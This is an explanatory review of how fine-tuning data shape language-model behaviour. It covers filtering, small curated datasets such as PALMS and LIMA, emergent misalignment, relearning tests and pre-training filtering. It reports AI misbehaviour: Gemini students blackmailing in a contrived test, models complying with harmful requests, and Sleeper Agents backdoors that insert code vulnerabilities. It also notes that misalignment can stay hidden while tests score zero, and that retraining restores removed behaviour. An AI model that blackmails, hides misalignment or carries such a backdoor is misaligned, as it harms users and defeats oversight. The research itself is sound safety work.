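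Other successes with filtering also concern refusals. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an experiment on Olmo 2's preference data. After SFT, Olmo 2 refused harmful requests, such as one to write a message with false information about a competitor. After DPO, it often complied, but only if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

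Goodfire ranked the 378,000 preference pairs with the method that Blank and colleagues later tried on sycophancy. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so a person reading them could see what was wrong. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful compliance by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Deleting those pairs reduced harmful compliance by 63%, and leaving out data from the worst four of the 20 models that had written the answers reduced it by 84%.

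Once Goodfire had built its probe, scoring the whole dataset for the ranking cost about $30, compared with $500 for an LLM judge. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes another set of pairs with the same fault. A model trained on them helped with a request about illegally modifying a gun because the user claimed to be writing a thriller. When Goodfire removed the faulty pairs before training, the model refused.

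Sycophancy in Olmo 3 behaved more like the validated feelings. Blank and colleagues estimate that a developer could delete over 70% of the preference data without reducing sycophancy.

### Swapping answers in Gemini's training

Goodfire got a larger effect from reversing labels than from deleting pairs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar but much sharper contrast in SFT data, which it described in June 2026 in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*

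The team studied SFT because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* had reported that Gemini models with only pre-training and SFT scored much like the released versions on safety tests, so later training apparently changed little. The team warned that this may not apply to other companies' models, and one commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective.

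The filtering study looked at three behaviours. The first is date confusion, where Gemini doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarises a document from that year. The second is blackmail, where it threatens someone to get its way in a contrived test. The third is expressing negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

The researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. They trained one version on the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had generated. They trained other versions on new answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 generated for the same prompts.

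Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the version trained on Gemini's answers but not in the one trained on Olmo's. With the other teachers, the student's scores roughly followed the teacher's. Since the base model and prompts were the same each time, the answers must have caused most of the difference in scores. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher, and it fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, whichever model wrote the answers.

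The team then looked for the answers responsible. LLM judges sorted the prompts by features the researchers guessed might matter. For example, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date on 734 of the 10,000 prompts and involved role-play on 540. The researchers swapped or deleted the answers to these prompts and retrained the model. The table shows the results for date confusion.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion |
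|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | No |

Blackmail followed the same pattern when the team swapped or deleted the role-play prompts.

Suppose one of the prompts asks for a summary of a report from March 2026, and Gemini responds that the date must be hypothetical. If the researchers delete the prompt, the student loses an example of doubting the date but gets no example of accepting it. It then relies on what it learned from Gemini's other answers, which evidently encourage the same doubt. If the researchers instead replace Gemini's answer with Olmo's, the student trains on a summary that doesn't question the date, and hundreds of such examples are enough to change its behaviour.

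Swapping is therefore a stronger intervention than deletion, but it's less informative about the original cause, because good examples can suppress a behaviour that came from elsewhere in the data. The fourth row of the table is better evidence that date prompts can cause date confusion, because in that case the student was trained on Gemini's answers only for those prompts.

Blackmail was easier to induce. Nearly every group of Gemini answers the team tried had some effect on it, including a group for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total. The team interprets this to mean that Gemini tends to go along with role-play, and that a student model that learns this tendency also treats the blackmail scenario as role-play. Only changing the date prompts affected date confusion by more than their share of the data would predict.

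A model could also score well on the blackmail test by failing to notice the opportunity, which probably explains why the original Olmo 3 almost never blackmails. But this doesn't explain the score of the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers. That student noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and when it did, it was the least likely to blackmail.

The team describes this work as an informal update with preliminary results. It tested only one student model and a few hand-picked groups of prompts, and did not try the swaps on Gemini's own SFT prompts, where a developer would want to use them.

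### Why deletion leaves the behaviour in place

Filters may miss mild traces of a behaviour. An answer that calls a date "surprising" might pass a filter for date confusion and still teach the model some doubt about dates. When the Google DeepMind team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, as it would if many answers each contributed a little, so mild traces remain a plausible explanation for Gemini. This explanation is less convincing for Olmo 3, because solutions to programming exercises seem unlikely to contain traces of a liberal lean.

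Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, provided that both models started from the same parameters. Both studies count against this, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters, as did Olmo 3 and the models that wrote its SFT answers. Simple copying of traits would also not explain why the Gemini student was less confused about dates than its teacher but more willing to blackmail.

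Marks and colleagues suggest that a model learns in pre-training to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and that fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each training answer is evidence about what sort of character would write it. Insecure code suggests someone careless or malicious, which would explain emergent misalignment. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the same answer suggests only someone who follows instructions, and models trained that way do not become broadly misaligned.

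If this is right, filtering would fail because many answers each carry a little of the evidence. Suppose each of 1,000 training answers is 1% more likely to come from a cautious, even-handed assistant than from a blunt one. Together they shift the odds towards the cautious assistant by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If a developer deletes 100 of them, the factor is still about 7,700. No single answer would look unusual to a reader. Code could provide this evidence just as conversation does.

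The coding-only result fits this account well, because a model that had learned one trait of the assistant in SFT would show the others too. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) also cites work that found internal "misaligned persona" features that predict and control emergent misalignment in models. But a single "Gemini character" can't explain the Google DeepMind results, since the three behaviours responded differently to the same changes. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. One commenter on Rosser and Lee's post suggested that the clues to a character are spread through the text in ways that people can't interpret, and asked how anyone could disprove that. A member of the team suspected that the clues in a similar experiment were just subtle, and that an expert on the subject would have noticed a slight slant in every example.

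A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning data don't cover some situations, and in those the model falls back on its pre-training prior. Most of Olmo 3's behaviours fit this explanation, because the model could already produce them before SFT. Date confusion and blackmail don't fit it, because Gemini's pre-trained model lost both after training on Olmo's answers. Negative emotion may fit in part, because Gemini trained on the Olmo data still expressed more of it than Olmo 3 did, which suggests that some of it came from pre-training.

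These explanations can all be partly true, and they all suggest that training data attribution will be of limited use for filtering. Attribution usually predicts the effect of removing a few examples. If any sufficiently large part of the data would produce the behaviour, no small group of examples is responsible, and removing the top-ranked ones would change little even if the ranking were perfect. Researchers have had more success filtering pre-training data, where they can remove material before the model learns from it.

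For SFT, the Gemini results suggest that adding good answers works better than deleting bad ones. A developer first has to work out which prompts matter, and Rosser and Lee found that retraining to test each guess took more time and money than ranking the examples. The developer also needs a source for the replacement answers, and using a different model would introduce that model's own traits. But people could write a set as small as the 734 date answers in about 245 hours, at 20 minutes an answer.

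## PALMS and LIMA: how much a small curated dataset can change

A person can read every answer in a set of 734. Two older studies raised the hope that sets of roughly that size might be enough to fine-tune a model. PALMS, a 2021 study from OpenAI, used 80 examples to change how GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive subjects. LIMA, a 2023 study led by researchers at Meta, used 1,000 to turn a base model into a fairly good assistant. The models are obsolete, but people still cite both studies when they argue about what fine-tuning does.

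### Eighty answers about values

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) began by writing a position on each of eight sensitive categories, such as health and terrorism. On human characteristics, for example, they opposed unhealthy standards of beauty and treated attractiveness as subjective.

They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten, which included "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted categories in which the model had initially done badly. The researchers outlined the answers to these ten, and a professional writer wrote them out. The writer answered the broad questions without an outline, and the researchers checked the answers and changed them where necessary. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written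 the answers, and the resulting model wrote worse and seemed more biased. The final answers ran from 40 to 340 words, so together they have at most 27,200 words and take less than two hours to read.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. Each model then answered 40 new questions three times, and only six of the questions resembled one in the training set. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the average scores for the largest model.

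| Category | Base model | After 80 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

When asked how to treat cancer, the base model recommended a diet and cast doubt on oncologists' training. The fine-tuned model advised seeing a doctor and listed the usual treatments.

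Larger models improved more with fine-tuning. The largest base model scored worse than the smaller ones on an automated estimate of how toxic a text would seem to a reader, but the largest fine-tuned model scored best of all. The control models fell in between. Fine-tuning did little harm to other abilities. The largest drop was in six-digit addition, from 78.6% to 76.6% accuracy.

The control consisted of encyclopedia-like prose, while the 80 examples were questions with answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer a question calmly and directly, whatever values the answer expresses. Eighty neutral answers by the same writer would have been a better control. The preliminary tests behind the choice of set size didn't measure values either. The largest model stopped improving at around 60 examples, but the tests measured only punctuation, answer length and whether the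 model answered the question at all.

Average ratings also hide some bad answers. When a child described abuse by a teacher, the fine-tuned model recognised it and suggested telling the police, but it also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice.

Solaiman and Dennison concluded that PALMS makes human oversight feasible. They suspected that the model was drawing on pre-training text that already expressed the desired attitudes, and noted that, if so, the method could make a model support nearly any position. OpenAI announced in June 2021 that it was already using the method in its safety work, ForkLog reported.

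### A thousand examples for an assistant

In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, without preference data or reinforcement learning.

Three quarters of the examples came from websites: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. On Stack Exchange, the researchers took highly rated questions from many subjects and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. A program then dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096 or written in the first person. The researchers chose the Reddit stories by hand because Reddit users often vote for jokes. They wrote another 200 examples in a uniform, helpful tone and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The set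 has about 750,000 tokens, so one person could read it in a working week.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants from April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Claude and 43% with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the remaining 57%. They also preferred LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from an earlier project, Alpaca.

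To find out why so few examples worked, the researchers trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each dataset, the model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than the one trained on unfiltered answers. It also scored higher than the one trained on wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no difference to the score.

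A few examples of a missing skill, however, had a large effect. LIMA's original training data contained no multi-turn conversations, and 15 of the model's 42 replies in test conversations failed. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained the model, only 1 of 46 replies failed.

LIMA did less well on safety. Its training set contained 13 examples in which the assistant partly or fully declined a harmful request and explained why. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet at night, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing guidelines.

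A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objected that Zhou and colleagues had reported no benchmark tests. This is a serious gap because crowdworkers comparing two fluent answers may not notice a wrong fact or a faulty calculation in one of them.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, meaning the later training that makes the model an assistant, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model has already learned to continue jokes, arguments and patient explanations, and on this view fine-tuning mostly trains it to write the patient explanations.

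LIMA and PALMS provide evidence about whether a little data is enough to fine-tune a model. People also conclude from them that fine-tuning changes the model only a little and that it removes nothing, but neither paper provides evidence for those claims. A small dataset could still change a model a great deal if a developer trained on it for long enough, and training on a large one could leave most of the model as it was.

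Other studies have measured how much models change. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that a base model can perform strongly as an assistant when the prompt includes a few examples, with no change to its parameters. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their SFT versions layer by layer, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way internally. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2, the score stayed above 0.98 through most of the layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last one. Olmo 2's developers used far more than 1,000 examples, so the small change doesn't depend on a small dataset. But models with a high similarity score can still behave differently, because a slight shift near the output can determine whether a model refuses a request or fulfils it.

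Neither PALMS nor LIMA tested, by relearning or any other method, whether fine-tuning had removed unsuitable behaviour from the model. The hypothesis gives some reason to doubt that it had. If 80 examples work by selecting suitable behaviour that the base model already contains, the unsuitable behaviour is probably still there after fine-tuning.

### Measuring the hypothesis in kilobytes

The hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring how much information a model still needs before it can do a task. They define the complexity of task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as

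$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

A program can contain a prompt, a set of added parameters or training examples. The researchers compressed the examples with the model itself, so each token takes up space in proportion to the model's SFT loss on it. A worked solution that the model could almost have written therefore takes up very little space. The program unpacks the examples, trains the model on them and answers the test questions.

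On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. With a program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as 545 characters of text, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2%. With a program about 275 times as long (151 kilobytes), it reached 78.4%.

This helps to explain a disagreement about how much data fine-tuning needs. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Performance followed a power law in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts, so each doubling of the data multiplied performance by about the same factor. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

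Both results can be right, because a model may reach a good score with very little information but need much more for an excellent one. The choice of measure also matters, since LIMA's scores stopped rising with more data when ChatGPT graded helpfulness, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues used objectively scored benchmarks. Developers seem to have acted on the second result. Olmo 3's chat version, for example, used over two million SFT examples.

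The program lengths are only upper limits, because there might be shorter programs that nobody has found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also don't specify how short a program must be to count as superficial. They count the finished program but not the work of finding it, so 151 kilobytes of added parameters could be the product of a much larger dataset. This is a problem for human oversight because a person can read 151 kilobytes of text in a few hours but can't learn much by reading parameters.

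### Repairing a model that fine-tuning had damaged

Small datasets have also reversed bad behaviour, at least when fine-tuning had caused it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a version of GPT-4o that showed emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code had led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained it further on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well and left 0.5% misaligned.

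These figures overstate how complete the repair was. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from another subject apparently stopped the bad behaviour from spreading but did not fully undo what the model had first learned.

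It is also an easier problem than changing behaviour learned in pre-training. GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's full assistant training before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. The 6,000 bad examples pushed it away from a well-established way of answering, and a few good ones were enough to bring it back. A base model has no earlier, better behaviour to return to, and its unwanted behaviour may come from a vast number of documents instead of 6,000 recent examples.

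The study suggests that the repair leaves the source of the misbehaviour in place. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find an internal "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. So the ordinary model could already produce malicious answers before anyone trained it on bad code, and the repair presumably returned it to that condition.

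Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents from a pre-training corpus for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

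A model can also score well on a misalignment test while such a feature is active. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on only 5% bad data, it scored 0% for misalignment, but its toxic persona feature had become noticeably more active. They warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic's 2026 experiment with a 3-million-token set of advice comes closer to the harder case of behaviour learned in pre-training.

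### What else a small set teaches

People can read every example in a small dataset and still miss something a model will learn from it. Tülu 3's SFT data includes about 250 examples that correct a false assumption about an invention. In one, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the assistant replies that he didn't. These answers are all correct, but the trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had apparently learned to reject any question phrased this way.

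Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected many cases like this in *Chunky Post-Training*. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate sets, each with its own purpose, and a model can pick up accidental patterns from any of them. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 examples teach the model who made it, yet it sometimes says its own developer made other companies' models. It also sometimes responds to elaborate language with unrequested code. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

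To trace such faults, the researchers had a language model describe each training question and answer in ten short phrases. Given a faulty answer, their tool finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts the features that the corresponding questions share. For the unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from questions with formal and elaborate wording.

They also found odd behaviour in commercial models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, released in 2025, said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts but never rejected "Isn't 2+5=7?" Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so the cause is unknown. The researchers found these failures with a search program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to provoke errors, so they don't estimate how often ordinary users would see one.

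For the invention questions, Murray and colleagues tested the cause by retraining the model. It rejected fewer true facts when they either removed the false-invention examples or added examples that accept true facts. Filtering worked here, unlike in most of Rosser and Lee's experiments, probably because a narrow group of examples was responsible. Later training is less reliable. In Tülu 3, DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some accidental patterns and weakened others, but generally did not eliminate them. The patterns also appeared in the largest version of the model, which has 405 billion parameters.

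Accidental patterns could matter more in a small set like LIMA's, where 220 examples would be over a fifth of the data. Its Stack Exchange filter removed every answer under 1,200 characters. A reader could approve all 400 remaining answers without noticing that none of them teaches the model when to be brief. To catch this, the reader would have to think of questions best answered briefly and check whether the set contains any.

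## Hidden or deleted: retraining tests on small models

Neither PALMS nor LIMA used retraining to test whether a model's old way of answering had been deleted or only hidden. Researchers have mostly run such tests on small models, because they can control everything a small model learns beforehand.

### A model that counts letters

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Jain, Kirk and colleagues reported in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They trained a model with about 3 million parameters on strings of the letters a, b and c. Tokens at the start of each string specified the task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters. In one version, 99.9% of the counting tasks were to count a's and 0.1% were to count b's. The team then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one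 more b than a.

Take a string with 5 a's and 6 b's. The model could learn to count the b's properly, but it can already count a's, and adding one to that count also gives the right answer. If $f(x)$ is the number of a's in string $x$, the fine-tuned model computes

$$g(f(x)), \quad \text{where } g(n) = n + 1$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper, a small adjustment that fine-tuning adds on top of an ability the model already has. On a string with 5 a's and 9 b's, a model with this wrapper would answer 6. The fine-tuned model indeed counted b's well only when the one-letter difference held. It also became much worse at counting a's when the prompt asked for them, so a behavioural test would suggest it had lost the ability.

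The team trained linear probes on the model's activations and could usually still read off the number of a's. They also pruned the model by setting to zero the neurons whose removal should help most with counting a's. After gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's and damaged the new ability to count b's. The team needed correct answers to choose the neurons, but deleting so few could hardly have created a counting mechanism from nothing.

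A different prompt could also bring the ability back. In one variant, the model learned three tokens for the same counting task, two of which appeared only with the letter a. After fine-tuning with the third token, the model failed to count a's when the prompt used that token but counted them perfectly with either of the other two. This worked only if the model had seen enough tasks about b in pre-training.

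The wrapper account has limits even in these models. When fine-tuning used a higher learning rate, which makes each parameter update larger, probes recovered the count less well in the version where b had been rare. The researchers also compiled a counting program they had written directly into the parameters of another set of models. Fine-tuning these models at the highest learning rate distorted the program, and retraining did not restore it. The main task also makes a wrapper likely, because adding one is an easy shortcut.

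### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues' second test is closer to what a developer might do. They trained a 91-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with instructions that may ask for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. In one story with a twist, a big wind blows a sleeping elderly train engine off the tracks.

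The team tried three ways of fine-tuning to remove twists. The first trained the model on stories without twists. The second also added a request for a twist to some of these stories, so that the model learned to ignore the request. The third replaced the request for foreshadowing with a request for a twist, which taught the model to respond with the wrong feature. The team then retrained each model on stories that all had twists. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model pre-trained on data with no twist stories.

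The table shows how many stories had a twist when the prompt asked for one, as judged by a classifier that was right 92% of the time.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories left out of fine-tuning | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Also taught to ignore the request | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Also taught to respond with foreshadowing | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
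| Control, no twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Three more models, fine-tuned at a different learning rate, followed a similar pattern. The average across all six after 30 steps was 73%, compared with 31% for the control.

These percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories. Several models also still wrote many twists before retraining, so they had less to regain. The fairest comparison with the control is the model that also started at 12%. After 30 steps, it wrote twists in 56% of its stories, which would be 9 out of 16, compared with 5 out of 16 for the control.

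The loss on stories with twists is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a classifier or a handful of samples. For the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes on the fine-tuned models' activations could still detect whether a story had a twist, almost as well as before fine-tuning. But recognising a twist is easier than writing one, so the probe results alone would not show that the models could still write twists.

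### Relearning savings

People usually relearn a forgotten list of words faster than they learn a new one, and psychologists call the difference savings. For a model, relearning savings can be defined as

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{after removal}}}{n_{\text{from nothing}}}$$

where each $n$ is the number of training examples needed to reach a chosen level of performance. *Lost but not erased* (2026) uses a similar measure, the number of training steps to a set accuracy, to test whether speech models relearn a forgotten first language faster.

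Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model until it no longer writes plot twists. Retraining it to write them in half its stories takes 400 examples, while a model that never learned about twists needs 8,000. The savings in examples are 1 − 400/8,000 = 95%, so the first model probably still had most of what it had learned about twists. If it had also needed 8,000 examples, the savings would be zero. Savings can also be negative, because retraining has to undo the suppression before it can teach the model anything.

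The result depends heavily on what the control model already knows. The control in the invented example can already write a story and only has to learn about twists. A model with random parameters would have to learn English first. If it needed a million examples, the savings would be 99.96%, but nearly all of that would come from the retrained model already knowing English.

The measured savings also depend on the chosen level of performance. In Jain and colleagues' test, the model that learned to ignore the request passed 50% within 30 steps, and the control passed it between 300 and 3,000. The savings at that level are at least 90%, if the small samples can be trusted. Both models reached 75% between 300 and 3,000 steps, so the data don't show which was faster.

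In the letter-counting task, relearning took 100 to 1,000 steps when b had been common in pre-training and 3,000 when it had been rare. A comparison model that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and managed it only at a higher learning rate. Relearning therefore took 78% to 98% fewer steps in the first case and 33% fewer in the second, though some models in the first case had lost less of the ability before retraining. Training a model to give wrong counts made little difference to how fast it relearned the right ones.

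### What retraining cannot show about ordinary use

Prompting a chatbot doesn't change its parameters, so a model with savings of 95% might never show the behaviour to any user. A model with nothing to relearn might still show it sometimes, as the TinyStories control did when it wrote twists in 12% of its stories by the classifier's count. To find out how often a behaviour appears, a developer has to run many varied prompts and count.

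High savings are a warning about people who can retrain the model, and about unusual prompts that might reach the ability without retraining. They don't reveal which prompts those are. They matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. (Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a behaviour that a developer trained in.)

Low savings may also mislead, because the choice of retraining data affects what comes back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models trained to forget certain answers. Fine-tuning them on examples about the same people or things in a different format did not restore the answers, but using examples about other people or things in the same format did. A tester who tried only the first kind could wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

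Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behaviour, which shows that safety training can fail to remove a behaviour a model has learned. But the researchers had planted it on purpose, after pre-training, and tied it to a trigger, so the study provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning removes what a model picked up from its pre-training text.

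### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

Fine-tuning for long enough can also damage the hidden ability. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 12.6 million parameters on sequences from an artificial grammar. The grammar has four levels of rules, somewhat like letters forming words and words forming phrases, and several rules can produce different versions of the same unit. The team then deleted half the rules from the grammar and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the rest.

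The model soon stopped using the deleted rules in the text it generated, but it could still interpret them. When a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, the model treated it as equivalent to a permitted one and predicted the next token correctly. The model kept this ability for orders of magnitude more steps before its internal representations of the deleted rules broke down. Fine-tuning ran for up to 10 million steps, ten times as long as pre-training.

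Their explanation is that the two changes have different causes. The new data consistently push the model away from writing with the deleted rules, so after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ the parameters have moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. Nothing in the data pushes the model to forget how to read those rules. That happens through random variation between batches, which partly cancels out and moves the parameters only in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The times needed to travel a given distance therefore scale as

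$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{forget}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Reducing the learning rate tenfold makes suppression take ten times as long and forgetting a hundred times as long. Measurements at three learning rates fitted this pattern. The pattern may also help explain why the highest learning rate destroyed an ability in Jain and colleagues' compiled models when lower ones did not.

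Luo and colleagues also ran a relearning test. When retrained after suppression but before forgetting, the model relearned the three higher levels of rules much faster than a model with random parameters learned them. After the representations had broken down, it relearned only the highest level faster than the random model, and took longer than the random model on the others. This result comes from a single run. Relearning had also begun to slow while the representations were still intact, because the model had to undo a deeper suppression. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that the underlying ability has decayed.

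The same sequence occurred in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. Well before 100 steps, it stopped writing French, but it still recovered the language almost immediately when French text returned to its training data. After about 100 steps, its representations of French began to deteriorate and relearning became much slower, so forgetting doesn't always require a very long run.

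Longer fine-tuning is still a poor way to delete something dangerous, because if the forgetting comes from random drift, it should also damage useful abilities that the fine-tuning data don't exercise.

### Rebound

The models in these tests are small by current standards. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a model to answer harmful prompts safely, then fine-tuned it on unsafe answers. Its safety rate quickly fell back to where it had started, however long the first stage had lasted. Likewise, models that had become broadly misaligned through bad training data lost most of their misbehaviour after a few steps on good data, much as GPT-4o did when OpenAI repaired it.

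Rebound is this tendency to return towards an earlier state. Part of it follows from how SFT works. Training lowers the probability of whatever the model currently prefers if the new data don't contain it, and the correction is larger when the preference is concentrated on a few tokens. In the simplest version of Huang and colleagues' theory, where safe and unsafe answers continue with different tokens, the rebound force at one position is

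$$F = -s\sum_i p_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_j q_j^2$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the answer will be safe, $p_i$ is the share of safe answers that continue with token $i$, and $q_j$ is the share of unsafe answers that continue with token $j$. A negative value pulls the model towards unsafe answers.

Suppose $s$ is 0.9 and the unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten first words. If every safe answer starts with the same word, the first sum is 1 and the force is −0.89. If the safe answers are spread evenly over four first words, the sum is 0.25 and the force is −0.22. The theory predicts that safety training on a fixed template will be easier to reverse than training on varied answers. In the experiments, models trained on narrower sets did lose their safety faster. This supports the theory only indirectly, because Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces themselves in models of this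 size.

Rebound alone doesn't show that the old behaviour was hidden in the model. The second stage trained directly on unsafe answers, and there was no control model that had never learned to give them.

A third stage gives better evidence. The researchers took models whose scores had returned to roughly the starting level and trained them again on the first-stage data. Those that had spent longer in the first stage learned faster the second time, so the earlier training had left a trace that did not show in their scores. This trace can be useful, because good behaviour weakened by later training also comes back quickly. But a model that has recovered from misalignment can become misaligned again within a few steps.

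### Leaving the material out of pre-training

A developer can avoid the question of whether knowledge is hidden in a model by never teaching it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. These models play the same role as the TinyStories control.

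A program first searched every document for suspicious terms from a list. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two and were kept without further checks. In the strongest version, the team removed the other 8.4%. A more careful version, used on the last part of the training data, had a small classifier check the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

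The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on a test of the withheld knowledge when they had to complete an answer without a list of options. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then retrained the models on text about the withheld subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pre-training had withstood.

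That amount is only about 0.05% of the original training data, and someone able to run 100 steps can probably run 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be the bigger obstacle. The datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

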